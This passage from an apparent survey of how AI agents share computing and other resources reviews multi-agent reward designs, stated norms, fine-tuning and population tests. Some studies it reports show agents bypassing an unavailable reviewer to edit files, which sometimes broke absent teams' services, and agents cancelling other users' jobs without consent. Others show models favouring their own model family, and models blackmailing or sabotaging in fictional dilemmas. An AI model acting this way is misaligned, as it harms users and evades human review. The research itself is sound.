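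Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand and gave the robot information about the cat even when the cat was out of view. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent instead learns to predict its own rewards, then applies the prediction to what it observes other agents doing. In one game with five agents, three have to pull a lever at once, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to anyone standing at it. Agents that learned only from their own rewards never pulled the lever. The best of the new agents reached the highest possible total of 17, matching agents that could read each other's true rewards, but the same agents pulled the lever every time. Adding a running record of who had gained most in the past spread the loss among the agents, though the total fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

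During training, these agents still have to see what the others observe and do. A computing service would rarely give one customer's agent that much information about another's.

### Penalising unequal results

Another approach compares results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human fairness from economics:

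reward = own reward − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which the agent is ahead

Each average covers all the other agents. The α term works roughly like envy and the β term like guilt. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. To do this, each agent has to see everyone's totals.

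Hughes and colleagues used two games that have since become standard tests. In Cleanup, five agents eat apples worth 1 point each, but apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns no points. In Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so a group that picks too fast destroys its supply. In either game, an agent can take 50 points from another agent's score as a fine by giving up 1 of its own.

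Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents ended up cleaning regularly. Envy worked better in Harvest. A single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much, but the fines, each equal to a loss of 51 apples, destroyed a large part of what the group gained.

The method assumes that unequal results reflect unequal behaviour. B is ahead of A because B's jobs are urgent, not because it takes more than its share. With the weights that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, 5 for α and 0.05 for β, A would run six jobs, more than it would if it were selfish. The sixth job takes only 1 point from A and brings B down from 30 to 24, level with A.

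The same problem appeared when Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, gave half the agents in Harvest 1.5 points per apple and the other half 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving altogether. Under a related method that penalises departures from an equal split, they singled out the high earners and used a beam to remove them temporarily from the game. Demir and colleagues corrected both methods by measuring each agent's results against its own range:

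adjusted result = (current result − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

They also allowed larger social weights for agents with more influence on the environment. With these and other changes, both types of agent cooperated, and the targeted attacks stopped.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the other's reward with concern for equality. For two agents, the quantity to maximise is

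(α × own return^ρ + (1 − α) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α measures selfishness. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour more equal results. The agents use expected future returns instead of past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples about to grow.

| Training reward | Cleanup runs in which both agents cleaned | Cleanup, total reward per step | Harvest, total reward per step |
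|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The Cleanup results are from a harder version in which cleaning failed half the time. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in 6 runs out of 10 with the combined reward and in 3 with inequity aversion. The Harvest comparison is weaker evidence because it used a single random seed. All of these groups had only two agents, which makes free-riding easier to overcome than in a larger group.

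Mohamed and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and found that a group can collect many apples while dividing the work very unevenly. The most productive group, whose agents valued each other's true rewards, collected 1,530 apples per episode. Its poorest member got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. When agents instead combined inequity aversion with their own estimates of the others' present and future rewards, each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the group collected about 12% fewer apples. The performance of this version collapsed when the agents could see only part of the map, because their estimates of future rewards became misleading.

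### Charging an agent for the difference it makes

A *difference reward* is the group's result with the agent minus the group's result without it. If the group's result is the sum of everyone's scores, the agent's own score is zero in its absence, so

difference reward = own score − (others' score without the agent − others' score with it)

The part in brackets is the external cost. If A runs five jobs, it earns 25 points and B loses 30, so A's difference reward is −5. If A runs two, the reward is 16 − 12 = 4, the highest possible. Charging A 6 points per job would have the same effect. *LOPT* (2023) takes this approach, using a central planner that learns a tax or allowance for each agent. This requires an authority over all the agents.

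*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains why the method works. A change in an agent's behaviour alters its difference reward by exactly as much as it alters the group's result, so the agent can't gain by making the group worse off. A considerate reward with a weight of 1 has the same property and also leads A to run two jobs, but the difference reward is easier to learn from. Suppose B's score varies by 20 points from night to night for reasons unrelated to A. Cutting back from five jobs to two improves the total by only 9 points, which A could easily miss. The difference reward subtracts out the variation in B's score, provided that variation is the same with and without A.

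To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to know what would have happened without the agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces a simulator that can replay any moment of a fire with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. Eight simulated crews and aircraft learned to contain fires. Their average burn score, a measure of how long the map burned, was 26.6% when they all received the same group reward and 20.9% when they received difference rewards. The score was lower with difference rewards in all eight pairs of runs.

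Outside a simulator, developers often train a second network to estimate each agent's contribution. In Moghaddasi's tests, this method did no better than the shared reward. The networks predicted the team's result well, but the contributions they assigned to individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. A developer who checked only the predictions would have missed the error.

Language model agents make replay easier because a saved text history can restore the exact situation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent from a team and measures how the joint result changes. But the rest of the team may behave strangely when a member is missing. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents contributed to one medical report, and each agent's difference reward also reflected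 how well the final writer handled an unfamiliar gap in its material.

The method can also miss harm that several agents cause together. Suppose a server crashes when it has more than 10 jobs, and three agents run 6 each. Removing any one agent leaves 12 jobs, so the server still crashes and each agent's external cost is zero. Designers can partly avoid this by also removing groups of agents, but that requires many more simulations.

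### Whose points are worth more

The methods lead A to different choices partly because they use different information about B.

| Reward | Jobs A runs | A's score | B's score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 5 | 25 | 30 | Nothing about B |
| Considerate, weight 1 | 2 | 16 | 48 | What B's jobs are worth to its user |
| Projected values, equal weights | 4 | 24 | 36 | B's situation, as A would experience it |
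| Inequity aversion | 6 | 24 | 24 | B's score |
| Difference reward | 2 | 16 | 48 | The total with and without A |

The two rewards that give the best total depend on B's jobs really being worth three times as much as A's. If B's user exaggerated and said five times, A would stop using the machine. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call differences in reward scales a classic philosophical problem and offer no general way to set the scales. The adjustment by Demir and colleagues would stop B from gaining by inflating its scale, but it would also erase a real difference in urgency.

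A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring losses in shared units, such as minutes of delay, or as a percentage of what each agent would have alone, as network engineers do. By the second measure, B loses 20% when A runs two jobs. Neither measure shows how much the delay matters to B's user, so the operator may still need to give users a limited number of urgent slots to ration among their own jobs.

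### When the neighbours are selfish

An agent with a considerate reward can score far less than selfish neighbours. Suppose one agent on the three-agent machine gives the others' scores a weight of 0.8. If the others run two jobs each, it also runs two. But if they are selfish and run three each, it runs only one. One of the selfish agents can then gain by adding a fourth job. The considerate agent responds by running none, and the other selfish agent also goes up to four. The selfish agents end with 16 points each and the considerate one with none.

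In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) also found that selfish agents can exploit considerate ones, this time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. An agent trained only to be considerate averaged 0.7 points when playing a selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. Hughes and colleagues had already described their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt worked only when nearly every agent had it.

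The usual remedy is to make cooperation conditional. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is not. The agent built by Morri and colleagues keeps a tally of how far its partner's actions fall short of what a cooperator would do. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperates again. Paired with the selfish learner, it raised their combined score to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two selfish learners.

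Retaliation was less useful in a small version of Cleanup. The total reward averaged 18 with the purely considerate agent, 16 with the retaliating one and 14 with two selfish agents, though the ranges overlapped. Morri and colleagues also tested only pairs, where it is always clear whom to punish. On a machine shared by more agents, retaliation also hurts agents that did nothing wrong. If two agents run two jobs each and a third runs three, one of the restrained agents can punish the greedy one by adding a job. This lowers the greedy agent's score from 15 points to 12, but it also lowers the other restrained agent's score from 10 to 8.

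A guaranteed minimum share seems better suited to due regard, which lets an agent keep its freedom to use the resource. If the considerate agent never goes below two jobs, its selfish neighbours gain nothing by going above three. The considerate agent then loses only 1 point by holding back, as in the first section. The designer has to know roughly what a fair share is, but the agent doesn't have to identify or punish anyone.

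### From games to real services

The experiments on sharing and exploitation all used small simulated games. Their agents could fail thousands of times, usually faced the same few partners, and received a score for every event that mattered. On a real service, users come and go, the agent can't see most of their losses, and a failed attempt harms somebody.

In the small Cleanup game, the considerate agent tried to zap its partner, which would temporarily disable it, about 11,000 times over training when the partner was a copy of itself and about 31,000 times when the partner was a selfish learner. The second figure varied widely between runs, but as with learned congestion control, good behaviour towards copies may not extend to other kinds of agents.

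The rewards are still useful during development. A company that wants its agent to share a computing service can simulate the service, run the same simulated night with and without the agent, and lower the agent's reward by the delay it causes other users. The simulated users should include greedy ones and ones with urgent work. After release, the agent doesn't need access to other users' private results, but it does need recognisable signs of congestion, such as slower responses. These signs have to mean the same thing on the real service as in the simulation.

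## Instructing and training language model agents to hold back

A developer or user can sometimes get a language model agent to limit its use of a resource without a new reward, by adding a *stated norm*, a rule of behaviour in words, to its instructions. This takes minutes. Training changes the model itself and takes far more work, but it may guide the agent in situations where nobody thought to write a rule.

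### The fishery and its universalization prompt

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five language model agents a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. In this simulation, called GovSim, each agent privately chooses its catch every month. The catches then become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if it lasts 12 months.

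If the lake holds h tons, the agents can take x tons without shrinking the stock as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, which means at most half. From a full lake, that is 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they catch all the remaining fish. Each agent ends with 32 tons, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tons a month.

Most of the models failed every time. GPT-4o did best, lasting 12 months in 8 of 15 runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Piatti and colleagues then tried *universalization*, a form of moral reasoning in which a person judges an action by what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average.

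The sentence raised a moral question, but it also gave the agents a number that many of them couldn't work out. Without group discussion, models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. Even a selfish agent has a reason to keep fish in the lake, so the improvement probably came at least as much from better foresight as from greater regard for others. Newer models calculate far better, and the 2024 scores are a poor guide to their performance. Researchers still use the simulation, though, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

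A developer could write a similar sentence for the four researchers' overnight computing budget, warning each agent that the budget will run out if everyone uses more than 25 million tokens. But the developer would need to know the size of the budget and the number of users, and both may be unknown for an open resource.

### When a limit becomes a target

Giving agents a number can also backfire. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and what they were worth, then made one request. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, each agent got the same fraction of what it had asked for.

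The system also capped every request at 30 units. One group of agents didn't know the cap, a second knew it, and a third knew it and also had a short norm to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed. The table shows how many times agents requested exactly 30 units when they needed fewer.

| What the agents knew | Told to maximise their own payoff | Told to maximise everyone's total |
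|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the number | 0 of 256 | 2 of 256 |
| The cap of 30 | 7 of 256 | 16 of 256 |
| The cap and the norm | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Inflated requests waste capacity. Suppose four agents share 100 units, and two need 20 each while the other two need 25 each. If they all request what they need, the requests total 90 and every task gets enough. If the two agents that need 20 ask for 30 instead, the requests total 110 and each agent gets about 91% of what it asked for. The two honest agents each fall about 2 units short, while the other two each hold about 7 units they can't use.

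The cap was the same throughout, so the agents must have been responding to the information. One explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of people and language models to drift towards a number they have just seen. Another is that the agents treated the limit as a hint about what is acceptable. A driver may take a speed limit as the normal speed for the road, and an agent may infer that whoever set the cap expected requests of about 30. Either way, a fact about the system can work like an instruction to ask for more. The norm removes the ambiguity by specifying how the agent should use the number.

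The effect was small, at most 6% of requests, and the experiment used four inexpensive models in a single round. Still, the result suggests that developers who show agents a quota should also explain its purpose.

The agents that were told to serve everyone over-requested more often. Abdullah X found an extreme case in GPT-4.1 Mini with no cap. When its goal changed from its own payoff to the total, average efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825. Some agents had reasoned that serving everybody justified requesting enough to meet everybody's demand, and several did so at once. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. Still, it illustrates why a general instruction to care about others is a poor substitute for an instruction about how much to take.

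The norm of honest requests doesn't determine who should get less than they need when the four tasks really need more than 100 units in total. An agent with due regard would also consider how much the others lose if it takes its full amount.

### Norms that agents choose by vote

A developer can let agents choose their own norm instead of writing one for them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built another simulated fishery, where the agents have to learn from results how their catch affects later payoffs. In each round, the agents decide how much effort to put into fishing, and may give up some of their payoff to punish another agent. Each agent then proposes a norm in about one sentence, and all of them vote. Every agent receives the winning norm for the next round.

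Every agent also has to eat a fixed amount per round. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so agents can fail by taking too little as well as too much. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of removing the voting, the agents' information about how their peers were doing, or both. The figures are averages over three models, and each run lasted at most 50 rounds.

| What the agents had | Average survival |
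|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 rounds |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 rounds |
| Voting only | 27.1 rounds |
| Both | About 23 rounds |

The last figure follows from the average across all four conditions. Voting helped considerably, while information about peers seems to have added little and may have done harm. Agents can copy a neighbour they see doing well, even if it does well by overfishing. Voting was less useful for GPT-4o, which lasted an average of 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

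Gupta and colleagues started some groups with altruistic beliefs, such as that the lake should be preserved for future generations, and others with selfish ones. When fish grew back quickly, altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes fished so little that a member starved. Due regard wouldn't require such restraint, since it lets agents use a resource when the resource can sustain that use.

### Working out a norm from what others do

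Agents need a channel to vote on a norm, and an agent that joins an established group may have missed the vote. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a newcomer can work out the local norm by itself. The study placed a model in a simulated café, shop or post office with five to nine scripted agents who already followed a hidden norm. Any agent that broke the norm got a visible red cross for one step. The newcomer had 200 steps to form a belief about the norm, then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

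The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't rely on familiar manners. Some govern which door to use or how a queue bends. Others divide a shared resource, for example by setting the order in which agents may claim seats. In every test, an agent that took the shortest path would break the norm.

| Who was tested | Finished the task without breaking any norm | Same, for norms about dividing resources |
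|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 67.0% |

The human figures overstate typical human performance because they use the best result on each norm, and they cover only half of the norms. Comparing the two GPT-5.6 Sol rows is more informative. The model can follow a strange norm fairly reliably once told what it is, so most of its failures come from not discovering the norm.

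Models learned mainly from their own mistakes. They learned less from seeing another agent get a red cross, and almost nothing from watching agents behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must keep a distance from agents outside its group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the belief only after it was penalized itself. On a shared server, an agent that learns this way has to harm other users before it learns what bothers them.

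Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions, but this raised its success on unfamiliar norms of the same type only from 0% to 13.7%.

NormGym may understate how well agents can learn due regard, because an agent can often work out that too many requests slow a server without seeing anyone punished for it. But NormGym's penalties are immediate and public, which may make norms easier to learn there than in practice, where a user whose job fails because of someone else's agent may never find out why. The safest course is to tell agents the norm whenever somebody knows it.

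### Training one agent to win over others

A model can also learn cooperation from examples. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained "seed agents" meant to spread cooperation to agents not trained for it. Their experiment used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five choose whether to cooperate or defect. Teammates argue in turn and then vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the ten rounds count for more, which makes defection tempting.

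Hsing and colleagues had a large model play 10,000 simulated games. They kept examples in which it cooperated and gave the common good as its reason, and dropped those in which it based its reasoning on retaliation. They then *fine-tuned* a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, by continuing its training on the examples they had kept.

In scenarios outside the training data, teams of five unmodified agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one agent with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and replacing all five raised it to 95.6%. Five agents fine-tuned on general reasoning examples cooperated in only 31% of rounds, so the improvement depended on the content of the examples.

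One scenario resembles sharing a computing budget, since agents cooperate by asking for a standard allocation of processors and defect by asking for priority. A single seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in that scenario, but only from 32% to 36% in a trade war with the same kind of payoffs. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the results suggest that the effect depends heavily on how the situation is described.

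The seeds worked mostly by persuasion. When a seed could recommend a vote but not argue for it, cooperation was 38% instead of 62%. This is a serious limitation for agents that cannot communicate. Persuasion can also spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for it, cooperation in a team of agents running another model fell from 62% to 13%.

Researchers also tested whether the training affected an agent's own conduct in a different game, Sugarscape, where 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. All the agents were instructed to exploit others, but trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. The training carried over to a new environment and largely held up against contrary instructions. Developers might welcome this result if they want an agent to refuse a user's order to take everything, but it also means that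 users can't count on the agent to follow their instructions.

None of this is quite due regard. Each round of the Red-Black Game offers one cooperative choice, and the seeds learned to make it regardless of what the other team did. A seed doesn't have to estimate how much its use of a resource harms others, or decide that two jobs are reasonable but three are too many.

### Whether trained values carry over

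Nobody can train an agent on every resource it will share, so trained restraint is useful only if it generalises. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a paper about a different problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. It compared several sets of training data for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

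| Training data | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of examples that resist similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, with answers that reason about ethics and values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the last set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the data look much less like the test. This set worked as well as one 28 times larger that was built to resemble the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was essential. Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the resulting model misbehaved 19% of the time.

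A second method used documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large, carefully built set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better than others can work better than only showing it good behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best.

Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found a case of poor generalisation. Training on similar dilemmas taught Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations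 more often than later models did. Their better methods improved results on particular tests, while Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out.

Without a test, it is safer to assume that an agent trained to hold back on one kind of shared resource will not hold back on another. A model could also learn to refuse blackmail, which is plainly wrong, and still misjudge whether to run a third job, which is wrong only if it takes too much from others.

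None of these studies trained due regard itself, but their results suggest how a developer might try. The training data could include conversations in which a user asks how much of a crowded server to use, with answers that consider who else is using it, what they would lose and which alternatives exist. Some examples would have to recommend using an idle machine fully, so that the model doesn't learn to hold back everywhere. The developer could then test the model on resources that the examples never mention, such as radio channels or booking systems.

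### Favours that go around a reviewer

Agents can also show regard for the wrong party. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, separate programming tasks in a shared workspace where each owned some of the files. If Alice needed a change to Bob's file, she had to ask a reviewer, who would check that it harmed nobody. The reviewer then became unavailable. Bob had permission to edit his own file, so he could do Alice a favour by making the change without review.

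Agents often did favours for each other, although nobody told them to and they gained nothing by it. This happened at least once in 58.8% of runs in FavorBench, a set of small artificial projects, and in 95% of runs in a set based on real software projects. In some FavorBench tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours harmed that team, even though there was always a safe way to make the change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe way, while up to 75% of the favours by Gemini 3.7 Flash did harm.

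Bob shows regard only for the agent whose request he is handling. Due regard covers people who are absent and haven't asked for anything, and an agent that is generally eager to help may overlook them.

Choudhury and colleagues tried two stated norms on GPT-6 Luna, which did favours on 86% of tasks without either norm. One told agents to send requests only to the reviewer. Alice stopped asking Bob directly, but Bob could still see her requests in the shared channel and volunteered, so favours fell only to 61% and did harm about as often as before. The other norm addressed the action that caused the harm, telling agents to edit only what their own task required, and it ended favours completely. However, it also rules out harmless help, and Alice can rarely finish her task without Bob's change.

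When agents on trap tasks learned which of their earlier edits had broken another team's tests, the share of favours that were harmful fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the total number of favours rose. Penalising harm had a similar effect on safety but made favours somewhat less frequent.

Helpfulness also depended on how busy the owner was. Cutting Bob's turns per task from 15 to 8 halved the rate of favours, and with 4 turns they disappeared. An explicit instruction to help then brought the rate back to 87%. Considerate behaviour seen in an agent with time to spare may therefore disappear under a deadline.

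### Regard that depends on who is asking

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether models act as though other models' welfare matters. They compared five models in seven settings, including a shared queue for two processors. One agent has already submitted six 18-minute jobs, which fill all the available time. A second agent arrives with six jobs of about 3 minutes each and can't run any of them unless the first gives something up. The instructions don't mention sharing or competing.

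Giving up one job would free roughly enough time for all six short ones, so one job in six, or 17%, is a reasonable benchmark for due regard. The agents gave up 22% of their jobs on average, from 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 34% for Grok 4.3. An average near the benchmark can still combine runs in which an agent gave up nothing with runs in which it gave up far too much. In one run, Grok offered to cancel four jobs so that the other agent could run its six.

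Asking for processor time made a large difference to how much other agents gave up. As the newcomer, Grok asked in only 23% of runs, while each of the other models asked in at least 86%. Agents gave up about 10% of their jobs for Grok and 21–28% for the others. Users who don't ask may therefore get less even among fairly generous agents, so an agent should check the queue for waiting jobs instead of relying on requests.

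The other agent's identity also affected how much regard models showed it, though not clearly in this queue. Averaged over all seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok showed less for other Groks. In a procurement task, Cassel and colleagues sometimes mislabelled the other agent. Claude shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, but only 15% with a Claude model labelled as GPT. It usually cited efficiency when it shared and the need to focus on its task when it refused, without mentioning the label.

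Cassel and colleagues can't tell whether concern for the other model caused any of this behaviour, which may instead come from a general habit of helpfulness. They also warn that regard between models could become a safety risk if it led an agent to shield another from human oversight, though they did not test for that.

Whatever its cause, the bias is a problem when agents share a resource. Each agent usually works for a person, and a user shouldn't get less computing time because their agent comes from a different company. None of the Chagos factors depends on who made an agent. The operator of a shared service can reduce the temptation by hiding model names and showing agents only what they need to judge the others' losses, such as how long each job will take and when it is due.

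## Testing many agents together

An agent that shares a queue well with one other agent may still do badly among many. Each agent's choice can be reasonable given what it knows, yet the combined result can be wasteful. A *population test* checks for this by running many agents on one resource at once and measuring the result for the group and for each agent.

### The overnight budget with and without a coordinator

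Paliskara and colleagues tested 25 versions of the overnight computing budget, with 4, 8 or 16 researchers. In one version, Nadia has 40 jobs that provide evidence for an executive meeting on Monday, Viktor has 10 for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a large build that can wait until Friday.

All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the 100-million-token budget after a little over five hours. Apart from Rosa's two-stage build, every job needs 15 hours, so those jobs stop about a third of the way through, and unfinished jobs count for nothing. A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and Viktor's first five, which together need 99 million tokens, and cancel the rest.

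Paliskara and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent, the *coordinator*, serves all the users. In the second, a silent team, each user has an agent but the agents can't communicate. In the third, the users' agents can send each other messages. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible plan's value, averaged over all the versions.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
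|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

The silent agents couldn't learn how important the other users' jobs were, but they knew their own users' wishes and could see every job on the machine and how much of the budget remained. Omar had told his agent to drop as many jobs as necessary if the night was tight, and Rosa had told hers to postpone the build. Those two agents could have cut demand from 288 million tokens to 126 million without hearing from anyone. If Viktor's agent had also dropped his five least useful runs, the remaining jobs would have fitted within the budget, so due regard alone could have produced a good plan in this version.

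Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took at least one action. In teams of 16, only 10% of Sonnet agents and 25% of GPT agents did. A Sonnet team of 16 therefore had fewer active members, on average, than a Sonnet team of 4. The larger teams had different lists of jobs, so their size may not explain the whole drop.

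Other agents did too much, interfering with their neighbours' jobs, which due regard gives them no authority to do. The system let any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Another language model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same version without it, so a test that measured only the total would reward it.

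Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the scores of Claude teams by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of 4 and 8 beat the coordinator. The comparison favours the lead, because its instructions were to use tokens where they did the most good, while the coordinator only had to do its best for everyone.

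In a related test, four users' agents shared one or two testing machines and had to get software changes approved before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value and coordinators a little over 90%. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priority order reached about 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents did about as well if they were also told to drop the least important change. A published priority order may therefore replace a lead where the users have no common authority to appoint one.

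### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group sometimes ignore a problem that each would have dealt with alone, because each leaves it to the others. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it among agents working for the same client. A project manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, and no program could do both.

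The teams' programs had a lower catch rate than a single agent's program, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a team's performance on one task poorly predicts its behaviour on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, and less of the gap on the news task.

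Having the programmers review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling each of them that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with power to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. The study covered only Claude models.

The idle agents on the overnight budget fit this pattern, although Paliskara and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. The explanation suggests being cautious about telling every agent to "protect the shared budget", since each can leave that to the others. Telling each agent to check the budget and postpone its own user's least urgent jobs makes this less likely, because it can't expect another agent to postpone those jobs.

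### When messages help

Paliskara and colleagues also simulated a fully booked clinic, where 17 to 52 agents tried to get urgent patients seen in time. To fit one in, an agent had to take a routine patient's slot and rebook that patient. In directly comparable runs, silent teams matched or beat talking teams for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for talking teams. The agents could all read a shared calendar and patient notes, so they needed messages less than the agents on the overnight budget did.

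When Opus 5 agents in talking teams failed an urgent patient, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They were too considerate towards whoever already held the slot, even though that person could have come another day. The researchers then instructed agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from a patient's relatives, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of coordinators without the instructions.

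In another test, agents shared a food order or a booking, and one user had a special request. The other agents' messages included the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent that placed the order had seen it before ordering in only 47–67%. In the rest, it ordered before the message arrived. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

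A single exchange of messages may also be too little for agents to coordinate. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) placed five agents around a table with five forks, where each agent needs both neighbouring forks to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, none can eat, which engineers call a *deadlock*. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of runs. One round of messages before each move reduced this only to 87%, but with three rounds, no run out of 20 deadlocked.

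The agents also avoided deadlock without messages when half were told to reach left first and the other half to reach right first. This works like the rules for which of two ships gives way. Asking the agents to think about what the others would do reduced deadlock to 5%.

### One warning on two roads

Thinking about others had the opposite effect in an experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 Mini chose between two identical roads every day. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes

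20 + 80n/N minutes

Each trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly between the roads, and 100 minutes if they all take the same one. Every agent was told to consider how others might react to the same information. Only the daily message sent to all the agents varied.

| Daily message | Average trip | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Almost everyone changed roads every day |
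| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | The crowd moved back and forth less |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min | The split stayed fairly even |
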